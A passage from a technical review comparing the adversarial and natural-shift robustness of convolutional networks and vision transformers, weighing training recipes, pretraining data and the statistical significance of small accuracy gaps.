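| ResNet-50 | 22.5 million | 49.0% | 61.0% |
| Swin-T | 27.5 million | 44.0% | 71.8% |
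| WideResNet-50-2 | 66.9 million | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| Swin-S | 48.8 million | 44.9% | 73.8% |

The transformers trained with MixUp, CutMix and gradient clipping, while the CNNs used none of these. But the paper also contains a closer match. To test gradient clipping, Mo and colleagues trained both families with clipping, basic augmentation, SGD, 40 epochs and the same ten-step training attack:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
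|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 61.0% |
| DeiT-S | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 51.1% | 60.8% |
| ViT-B | 48.3% | 64.2% |
| Swin-B | 45.3% | 74.0% |

ResNet-50 scored 1.9 points higher than DeiT-S on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points higher on Imagenette. All the Imagenette scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test set of 500 images, so the 0.8-point gap would be four images. ViT-B scored 3.4 points higher than WideResNet-50-2 on Imagenette, but it is almost 30% larger.

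Only Swin had a large advantage on Imagenette, and it did worst on CIFAR-10, so attention in general cannot be the cause of the advantage. Mo and colleagues suspect that Swin's design depends on high-resolution images with objects at several scales, so it is poorly suited to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images. Imagenette is also closer to the pretraining data, since the networks had already learned its ten classes from ordinary ImageNet images. A modern CNN such as ConvNeXt might have done as well as Swin, but the comparison did not include one.

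Mo and colleagues also reported that Swin-B scored slightly higher than WideResNet-50-2 on the full ImageNet-1k, 38.6% to 38.1% at 4/255. Swin-B trained for only ten epochs, but with two additions designed for transformers. Early in training, these randomly block gradients through some attention layers and remove the perturbation from some patches, which weakens the attacks much as epsilon warm-up does. Swin-B reached 37.9% without the additions, so the result is best treated as a tie between models trained with different recipes.

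A lead on ImageNet can also disappear on smaller images. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, already robust at 8/255, on three smaller datasets and compared it with the XCiT-S12 of Debenedetti and colleagues.

| Dataset | ConvNeXt-T with stem | XCiT-S12 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, before fine-tuning | 29.6% | 25.0% |
| Flowers-102 | 50.9% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.3% | 32.2% |
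| CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 56.1% |

The CNN kept most of its lead on Flowers-102, where the images were the same size as in the original training, but none of it on CIFAR-10. In the larger pair, ConvNeXt-B was ahead by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and XCiT-L by 0.8 on CIFAR-100. The two groups trained their models separately, so these are not matched comparisons.

### Fifty million generated images

WideResNets led the CIFAR leaderboards for years. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues argued that transformers had lagged because they overfit small datasets. To counter this, they added 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, the same images that the best WideResNets already used.

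Both sides trained with TRADES, whose loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, KL is the penalty for a changed prediction, $x'$ is the perturbed image, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. All networks in the table used 50 million generated images and a batch size of 1,024. The perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was 8/255.

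| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-70-16, modified design | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

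The main claim is that the transformer leads by 3.9 points, but the transformer was trained for 10,000 epochs and the CNN for 2,000. At equal epochs, ViT-B/2 led the ordinary WideResNet by 0.6 points and the modified one by 0.2. On CIFAR-100, its lead at equal epochs was 0.07 points. ViT-L/2, which has 13% more parameters than the modified WideResNet, led it by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.

ViT-B/2 matched or slightly beat the WideResNet with little more than half the computation per image (21.85 billion operations versus 38.81 billion). But the longest run, 10,000 epochs of ViT-L/2, took roughly 16 times as long as the 2,000-epoch run of ViT-B/2, partly because the larger model processed only about a third as many batches per second.

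A fairer comparison for that longest run is with the WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. According to Wu and colleagues, it also trained for 10,000 epochs, on 300 million generated images of better quality, and reached 73.71%. The transformer still scored about 1.2 points higher with less data and fewer parameters, which is better evidence for it than the headline comparison.

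The recipes were close but not identical. The transformers used Lion, a newer optimizer, while the WideResNets used SGD. Lion barely changed the result for a smaller WideResNet (67.4% instead of 67.3%), so using SGD probably did not put the CNNs at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues also tuned $\beta$ for the transformer, choosing a value of 3 based on accuracy on the test images. With the usual WideResNet settings ($\beta$ of 5 and label smoothing of 0.1), ViT-B/2 scored 71.07%, the same as the modified WideResNet.

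The generated images themselves made a far larger difference. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures and tested it with PGD-40:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Replacing every real image with generated ones added almost 17 points. Some of that gap may be due to overfitting, since the researchers trained for 1,000 epochs on 50,000 real images and used the last weights rather than the best ones. Longer training helped in only one of the two CIFAR-10 studies. Mo and colleagues gained nothing by going from 40 to 80 epochs on real images alone, while Wu and colleagues gained 1.2 points by tripling training from 2,000 epochs with generated images.

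The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with transformers doing worse than convolutional networks with little data and better with a lot, but the experiments differed in more than the amount of data. ViT-B/2 cuts each picture into patches of 2 × 2 pixels, which gives 256 tokens, whereas Mo and colleagues used 4 × 4 patches and 64 tokens. Smaller patches alone had made the transformer PVTv2 much more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. Training a WideResNet and a ViT with and without the generated images, while keeping everything else fixed, would isolate the effect of the data.

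### Forty pretrained networks on six small datasets

Many developers have only a few thousand images and must fine-tune an existing network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the broadest comparison for this case. It covers 40 sets of pretrained weights, which the paper calls backbones, for networks with 5 to 90 million parameters. Its six datasets contain images of aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite views, and each has 1,020 to 6,922 training images.

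The researchers fine-tuned every backbone with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, under three protocols:

- 50 epochs, with updates to all weights
- 5 epochs, with updates to all weights
- 50 epochs, with updates to the final layer only

The training attack used ten steps at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. For each combination, an automated search chose the learning rates, weight decay and schedule within a fixed 140 minutes of computing time. This is close to tuning each combination separately with equal effort, although the search could try more settings for faster networks.

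Each network then faced five tests per dataset: clean images, AutoAttack in the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms, and common corruptions such as blur. That makes 30 combinations of dataset and test. The main ranking uses the Borda score, and a second measure adds up the accuracies:

$$B(i) = \sum_{v=1}^{30}\big(m_v - \mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big), \qquad S(i) = \sum_{v=1}^{30} a_v(i).$$

Here $\mathrm{rank}_v(i)$ is the place of configuration $i$ in combination $v$, $m_v$ is the last place and $a_v(i)$ is the accuracy. With 80 configurations and no ties, first place earns 79 points and last place none, so the maximum over the 30 combinations is 2,370. The Borda score rewards consistency but ignores margins, since a win by 0.1 accuracy points earns as much as a win by 20. Dividing $S$ by 30 gives the mean accuracy, which does reflect margins.

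These were the top eight after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, all with TRADES:

| Rank | Network | Type | Pretraining | Borda score | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-B | CNN | ImageNet-22k | 2,281 | 66.0% |
| 2 | CoAtNet-2 | hybrid | ImageNet-12k, then 1k | 2,127 | 62.5% |
| 3 | CoAtNet-2 | hybrid | ImageNet-12k | 2,116 | 62.9% |
| 4 | ConvNeXt-B | CNN | captioned images (LAION-2B) | 2,067 | 64.7% |
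| 5 | ConvNeXt-B | CNN | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 2,001 | 56.7% |
| 6 | EVA02-B | transformer | ImageNet-22k, without labels | 1,995 | 58.7% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-B | CNN | captioned images (LAION-Aesthetics) | 1,992 | 60.8% |
| 8 | Swin-B | transformer | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 1,990 | 60.2% |

ImageNet-22k is another name for ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXt-B won by a clear margin on both measures, and a CNN did best on each of the six datasets. The paper concludes that CNNs with supervised pretraining on large datasets often perform best.

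The pretraining sources were not balanced, however. ConvNeXt-B had seven sets of starting weights and ViT-B had eight, but Swin-B and EVA02-B had one each. ConvNeXt-B did best with weights trained on ImageNet-22k without further training on ImageNet-1k, and Swin-B was never tested with these. ViT-B's eight sets included two self-supervised versions with no CNN counterpart, one of which ranked 79th of 80 with TRADES. Averages over all CNNs and all transformers are therefore misleading, and comparing networks with the same pretraining source is better. The next table gives mean accuracy with TRADES.

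| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 54.7% | not tested | 41.7% |
| ImageNet-22k | 66.0% | not tested | 30.7% |
| ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 56.7% | 60.2% | 25.9% |
| Captioned images (LAION-2B) | 64.7% | not tested | 42.8% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet-1k | 55.4% | not tested | 30.9% |

ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 13 to 35 points with every source of pretraining data, so unequal data does not explain that gap. In the one row that includes Swin-B, it had higher mean accuracy than ConvNeXt-B, but their Borda scores were nearly tied. The same happened with ordinary adversarial training. At the large size, the benchmark therefore supports choosing ConvNeXt over ViT, but it does not support a general advantage for CNNs over transformers. Among smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt-T clearly led Swin-T, 52.0% to 33.3%.

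More pretraining data also had opposite effects on the two main architectures. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k raised ConvNeXt-B's score by 11 points and lowered ViT-B's by 11, with changes in the same directions under ordinary adversarial training. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that the larger collection made almost no difference. The starting weights should matter more here because a few thousand images can replace much less of what a network has already learned. However, ConvNeXt-T with TRADES did slightly worse from ImageNet-22k than from ImageNet-1k, so not every ConvNeXt benefits.

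ViT-B's training may have partly failed, since some of its results are very low, including a mean accuracy of 26% even with clean images counted. Mo and colleagues needed gradient clipping to train ViT-B on small datasets at all, and the benchmark does not list gradient clipping among its settings. The search may also have had time for only a few attempts with such a large network. If so, the gap to ConvNeXt-B would show that ViT-B is harder to fine-tune, which matters in practice, but not that it is less robust when training succeeds.

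ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, the usual pair, gave no consistent winner (mean accuracy, 50 epochs of full fine-tuning):

| Starting weights, all from ImageNet-1k | Fine-tuning method | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | ordinary adversarial training | 26.3% | 28.0% |
| Standard training | TRADES | 29.6% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training | ordinary adversarial training | 39.3% | 37.2% |
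| Adversarial training | TRADES | 32.8% | 44.0% |

Each network won twice, and changing either the loss or the starting weights reversed the order. The starting weights also affected ConvNeXt-T's lead over DeiT-S, which was 29 points with TRADES from standard weights but only 5 from robust weights, where DeiT-S had a slightly higher Borda score. The transformer ViT-B, however, did worse with robust weights than with standard weights.

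When only the final layer was trained, the robust DeiT-S ranked first and second, ahead of the robust ConvNeXt-T. The pretrained features stay fixed in this protocol, so the result depends almost entirely on how robust they already are. The top-ranked DeiT-S had a mean accuracy of only 30%, less than half of what ConvNeXt-B reached with full fine-tuning. The CNN that ranked first after five epochs averaged 20%. The shorter protocols therefore mostly rank networks that do not yet work well, and the 50-epoch results are the better guide for anyone with enough compute to train that long.

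## Does matching the recipe close the gap on naturally shifted images?

Image classifiers also fail on pictures that nobody designed to fool them, such as blurred photographs or familiar objects in odd settings. Bai and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on such images in the same study that found the two models tied under adversarial training, but here DeiT-S stayed ahead even when ResNet-50 was trained with the DeiT-S recipe.

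### Average cases and worst cases

An attacker looks for the change that hurts a particular network most. Fog or camera shake has no such aim. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore define corruption robustness as an average over a set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

Adversarial robustness depends on the worst allowed perturbation of each image, so a network can have high adversarial robustness but low accuracy on naturally shifted images, or the reverse. For example, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 1.7% of a set of unusually hard photographs, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

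Bai and colleagues used three test sets:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 computer-generated corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to the usual test images at five strengths. Its score is an error, so lower is better.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 real photographs of ImageNet objects that ResNet-50 networks misclassified.
- Stylized-ImageNet, from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, repaints each image in the style of a random painting. This removes most local texture but largely keeps the object's shape.

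The ImageNet-C score is the mean corruption error (mCE). If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, then

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older CNN, stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in the original paper but 57.9 in the 2021 comparison, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

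ImageNet-A puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each candidate photograph and discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A new ResNet-50 is likely to share many of these networks' mistakes, while a transformer may make different ones.

### ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's recipe

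In the fully aligned run, Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's optimizer, schedule and heavy augmentation. They then looked for a better ResNet-50 recipe by changing each of these in turn. The best recipe combined SGD, a cosine schedule, RandAugment and MixUp. All runs lasted 100 epochs and used only ImageNet-1k.

| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
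|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual CNN recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, fully aligned with DeiT-S | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Fully aligning the training recipes narrowed the gap only a little. The best recipe closed about a third of the original gap on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two test sets. Bai and colleagues understate the effects of training choices when they call them "subtle".

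Still, DeiT-S led on all three tests, even though the researchers gave ResNet-50 an advantage by choosing its best recipe based on its scores on these same test sets. They did no such search for DeiT-S. ImageNet-A's selection of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong cannot explain the whole result, because the other two test sets do not select images this way.

A run of 100 epochs is short for a transformer, so Bai and colleagues also trained both networks with the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe. DeiT-S then had higher clean accuracy than ResNet-50. They considered this comparison unfair to the CNN, so they added ResNet-101, which has about twice as many parameters as DeiT-S but nearly the same clean accuracy.

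| Test, after 300 epochs of training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.1% | 80.2% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 8.8% | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 50.3 | 45.8 | 42.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 9.5% | 11.9% | 15.1% |

Matching the models on clean accuracy instead of size reduced the ImageNet-A gap from 10.4 points to 1.6, but DeiT-S kept a clearer lead on the other two tests. DeiT-B also led ResNet-200 on all three tests at similar clean accuracy. The longer recipe raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-A score from 4.5% to 8.8%, so training length matters here too.

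### The case for self-attention

GELU closed the gap under adversarial training and CutMix closed it against texture patches, but no change to the optimizer, schedule or augmentation closed it on naturally shifted images. Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures" caused this gap. However, they do not list GELU among the changes in these runs, although they had earlier counted it as part of the transformer's recipe.

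Two further experiments supported this conclusion. The first was distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S taught by ResNet-50 reached 10.9%. The students' results on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet were also closer to those of their own architecture than to their teacher's.

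The second experiment tested a hybrid network of about 21 million parameters, which fed the features of a small ResNet into a small DeiT. All the networks in this test used the DeiT recipe. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. The pure DeiT-S had beaten the ResNet-50 trained with that recipe by 7.7 and 4.8 points, so adding transformer blocks recovered only part of DeiT-S's advantage.

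Both experiments are good evidence that architecture matters, but neither isolates the effect of attention. DeiT-S also differs from ResNet-50 in its large patches, its constant grid size, and the number and placement of its activation layers and its normalization layers, which keep features within a steady range. The hybrid added whole transformer blocks, which introduced several of these differences along with attention.

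### Redesigned CNNs with the same recipe

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested the other features directly. The study shares two authors with the 2021 paper but reaches the opposite conclusion about attention. The researchers trained their small networks on ImageNet-1k alone with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe, kept the computation per image close to that of DeiT-S, and changed only the CNN's design.

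They started from a ResNet with depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel of features separately and so reduce the computation that large filters require. They then added three design elements inspired by transformers. They tested on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, as well as ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
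|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| ResNet with depthwise convolutions | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1 | 41.3% | 29.1% |
| with 16 × 16 patches | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3 | 44.8% | 32.0% |
| and 11 × 11 filters | 79.0% | 18.8% | 42.5 | 45.2% | 32.4% |
| and fewer activation and normalization layers | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3 | 45.9% | 33.0% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |

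The finished CNN has no attention, yet it matched DeiT-S on ImageNet-C and beat it on the other three shifted test sets. Three other block designs with the same kinds of changes beat DeiT-S on all four, and the best of them reached an mCE of 40.9. In the first CNN, cutting the image into large patches brought most of the improvement but lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. In the best design, removing activation and normalization layers also helped considerably.

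Replacing the patches with a convolutional stem raised this network's clean accuracy to 79.6% but worsened its mCE to 48.4. Singh and colleagues had found that such a stem greatly improved adversarial robustness, so the same design choice can have quite different effects on the two kinds of robustness.

Wang and colleagues chose their CNNs' patch sizes, filter sizes and layer positions using results on the shifted test sets, but did not change DeiT-S. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that CNNs are better than transformers in general. The unequal search weakens the conclusion that a CNN can match DeiT-S without attention much less, because one successful CNN is enough to support it.

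ImageNet-A was an exception. At the standard 224 × 224 resolution, DeiT-S scored 19.9%, ResNet-50 7.0%, and the four redesigned CNNs between 11.8% and 14.0%. At 320 × 320, DeiT-S rose to 23.6% and the best redesigned CNN to 22.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that higher resolution helps the CNNs more because objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual. The redesign closed only about half of the original gap at 224 × 224, so attention may still matter on this test.

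The recipes were less closely matched for the larger networks, because Wang and colleagues used ConvNeXt-B's recipe to train the CNNs they compared with DeiT-B. Three of the four CNNs beat DeiT-B on all four shifted test sets. The ordinary ResNet-200 beat DeiT-B slightly on ImageNet-R (45.1% to 44.7%) and by 2.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch, so the transformer did not lead on every test set even before the redesign.

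### Separate recipes and more pretraining data

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, deliberately left the recipes unmatched. They objected that Bai and colleagues had weakened DeiT by shortening its training and removing some regularization. They may be right, but weakening DeiT cannot explain why DeiT-S won, and the 300-epoch runs largely address the objection.

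Their main comparison used released networks, each trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k with its developers' own recipe. This comparison is useful for choosing among finished networks, but it separates the effects of architecture and training less well than a matched experiment can.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 48.6% |
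| Swin-B | 84.7% | 49.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 24.2% | 43.2% | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | 85.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 48.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4% | 47.1% | 61.5% | 46.0% |

ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B on every test. At the large size, ConvNeXt did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, while Swin did better on ImageNet-A. Pinto and colleagues found "no clear winner", partly because they also measured calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Swin-L had the lowest calibration error on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and ConvNeXt-B had the lowest on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ordinary test set.

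Pretraining data made a much larger difference than the choice between ConvNeXt and Swin. Without ImageNet-21k pretraining, ConvNeXt-B scored 35.8% on ImageNet-A and Swin-B scored 34.4%. With ImageNet-21k pretraining and the image preparation recommended for each network, they scored 52.6% and 49.9%. Both gained more than 15 points, and the gap between them stayed below 3 points. By contrast, Singh and colleagues gained almost nothing from ImageNet-21k in adversarial training on ImageNet.

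Training recipes explain more of the gap on shifted images if the recipe includes the pretraining data. In a test by Hendrycks and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4%, a larger gain than any change of optimizer or augmentation produced in the 100-epoch experiments. Extra data does not explain DeiT-S's lead in those experiments, because neither network had any. But a difference in pretraining data could easily mislead anyone who compares a pretrained transformer with a CNN trained on ImageNet-1k alone. In an earlier workshop paper, *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021) urged researchers to study how pretraining, fine-tuning and architecture interact.

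Image preparation can also reverse a ranking. With the standard resizing and cropping, a pretrained variant of ResNet-50 scored 11.0% on ImageNet-A, far behind ViT-B/16. With the preparation recommended for each network, the ResNet-50 variant scored 26.9% and ViT-B/16 scored 23.3%.

### Does attention make networks rely on shape?

In recent work, Mondal and Jagtap still attribute transformers' better results on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R largely to a "shape bias of self-attention", meaning that attention leads a network to recognize objects more by outline than by texture. This explanation holds only if attention produces a shape bias and that bias improves accuracy on shifted images.

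The evidence for the first step is mixed. Pinto and colleagues tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. ViT-L/16 chose the shape's class on 47.2% of them, more than any other network. But ViT-B/16 (30.8%) and ConvNeXt-B (30.6%) were about equal, and Swin-B scored lower than both (27.0%). Training data can also give a network without attention a shape bias. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, the share of its shape-or-texture decisions that followed shape rose from 22% to 81%.

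Whether shape bias improves robustness depends on the test. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on stylized images, which increased its shape bias, and it was more robust to most of the distortions they tried. But when Hendrycks and colleagues tested training on stylized images, it added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S had its largest lead. Shape bias is therefore a poor explanation for that lead.

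*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* examined attention in ViT-S on 100 ImageNet classes by adding a penalty that made different tokens attend to less similar parts of the picture. The penalty changed the attention patterns substantially but had no detectable effect on robustness to natural shifts at equal clean accuracy. This is evidence against judging robustness by how attention maps look. It is less informative about whether attention is needed, because every network in the experiment had it.

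Comparing ViT-S with Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, the CNN with the same patch size and constant grid, would be more informative. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), ViT-S reached 79.8% clean accuracy after standard training and the CNN reached 79.7%. None of the three main studies of shifted images included this pair.

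## How large must a difference be to count?

Many of the gaps between CNNs and transformers are only one or two percentage points. A gap that small can come from the choice of test images, random variation in a single training run, or an attack that works better on one network than on the other.

### Error from the choice of test images

A robust accuracy is an estimate from a sample of images. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the network classifies image $i$ correctly under attack and 0 if it does not. If the true share of correct answers is $p$, each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$. The measured accuracy $\hat p$ is the average over $n$ independently drawn images, so its variance is $n$ times smaller. Its standard error, the typical distance from the true value, is

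$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 35.5%, $p(1-p)$ is 0.229. Dividing by 50,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0021, or 0.21 percentage points.

| Test images | Accuracy | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 35.5% | 0.21 points | ± 0.4 points |
| 5,000 | 35.5% | 0.68 points | ± 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.6 points | ± 3.1 points |

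Croce and colleagues considered it infeasible to run computationally demanding attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet test images, so RobustBench uses a fixed random sample of 5,000. The ARES-Bench scores come from only 1,000 images. Reznik and colleagues retested four of the ARES-Bench networks on the same 1,000 images, which confirms the scores but does not reduce the sampling error. Swin-L's 2.2-point lead over ConvNeXt-L on ARES-Bench is only about as large as the standard error of the difference.

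### Three results for one pair of networks

Bai and colleagues reported 35.51% for the GELU ResNet-50 and 35.50% for DeiT-S on the full test set, a difference of five images. On the 5,000 RobustBench images, Singh and colleagues list that paper's ResNet-50 at 35.54% and its DeiT-S at 36.56%. Croce and Hein measured 36.7% for ResNet-50 and 35.6% for DeiT-S before fine-tuning this pair against several norms. The gap therefore ranged from about one point in favor of DeiT-S to about one point in favor of ResNet-50.

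If the two scores in the second test came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3554 \times 0.6446}{5000} + \frac{0.3656 \times 0.6344}{5000}} \approx 0.0096,$$

or 0.96 points. DeiT-S's lead of 1.02 points is about one standard error. Two equally robust networks would show a gap at least that large in nearly 30% of such tests.

But both networks faced the same images, and this calculation ignores that. Many images are easy for both networks or hard for both, and these say nothing about which is better. A paired test uses only the images on which the networks disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only DeiT-S classifies correctly under attack and $c$ the number that only ResNet-50 does. Then

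$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Here $b-c$ is 51. The published totals do not reveal $b+c$, and the conclusion depends on it:

| Images on which the networks disagree | Standard error | DeiT-S's lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.45 points | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 points | 1.6 |
| 2,306 (as if their errors were unrelated) | 0.96 points | 1.1 |

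The lead would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level if the networks disagreed on fewer than about 680 images. Bai and colleagues released their models, so anyone could run the attack and count the images on which the networks disagree.

Even then, there would be reason to doubt the result. The 5,000 images are a random part of the 50,000 on which the two networks tied. If both papers measured robustness in the same way, DeiT-S did better on the smaller set by chance. The less often the networks disagree, the less plausible such a chance difference is, and the more likely it is that the evaluations differed. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch could change one model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points on the 5,000 images, probably because of small differences in resizing. Randomness inside AutoAttack is a less likely cause, because when they repeated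 the attack with four random seeds on each of four networks, the standard deviation was below 0.02 points for every network.

Comparing results from different test sets can also exaggerate an improvement. Debenedetti and colleagues compared their DeiT-S result on 5,000 images with Bai and colleagues' result on 50,000, which made a gain of 1.3 points look like 2.4.

### Error from training only once

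The standard error estimates how much the measured difference between two trained networks would vary with the choice of test images, but not how much it would vary if the developers trained the networks again. A number called the seed determines each run's random initial weights and the order of its training images. Even if a paired test on a million images established that one particular DeiT-S is more robust than one particular ResNet-50, the next pair of training runs might reverse the order.

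Bai et al., Singh et al. and Debenedetti et al. each report one robust accuracy per network, with no spread across training runs. Debenedetti et al. do give confidence intervals over three runs for their measurements of attack strength. The obvious reason for not repeating the training is the computing time required. Singh et al.'s experiments took about 20,000 hours on single A100 processors, and five runs of everything would have taken about 100,000.

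Published estimates of seed variation in adversarial training mostly come from small networks and small images:

- In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), five runs of ordinary adversarial training with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.18 points under PGD-100.
- *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) gives 0.15 points for five runs of ResNet-18 on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100.
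- *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) gives larger values for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Over four runs each, two training methods had standard deviations of 0.61 and 0.74 points under $\ell_\infty$ attack.
- *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) lists spreads of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, for attacks that change only a few pixels.

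If each architecture has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs and the experimenter trains each one $r$ times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/r}$. With one run each, that is 0.25 points for $s = 0.18$ and 0.85 points for $s = 0.6$. When both models have a convolutional stem, ConvNeXt-T's final lead of 1.4 points over ViT-S would be convincing in the first case but weak in the second, even before allowing for the choice of images. Its 4.6-point lead without the stem would be convincing in both cases.

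None of these estimates covers a transformer or full ImageNet, where variation could be larger. When some runs succeed and others collapse, as with ResNet-50 under heavy augmentation, the number of failures is more informative than a standard deviation.

Standard training seems more predictable. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5 points over 50 seeds for the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The figures come from Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021). Picard lacked the resources to train the ImageNet models from scratch, so full training might vary more.

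Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argued that most of this variation is not a real difference in quality. He trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. If $q_i$ is the share of runs that classify image $i$ correctly, and errors on different images are independent, the variance between runs is

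$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i).$$

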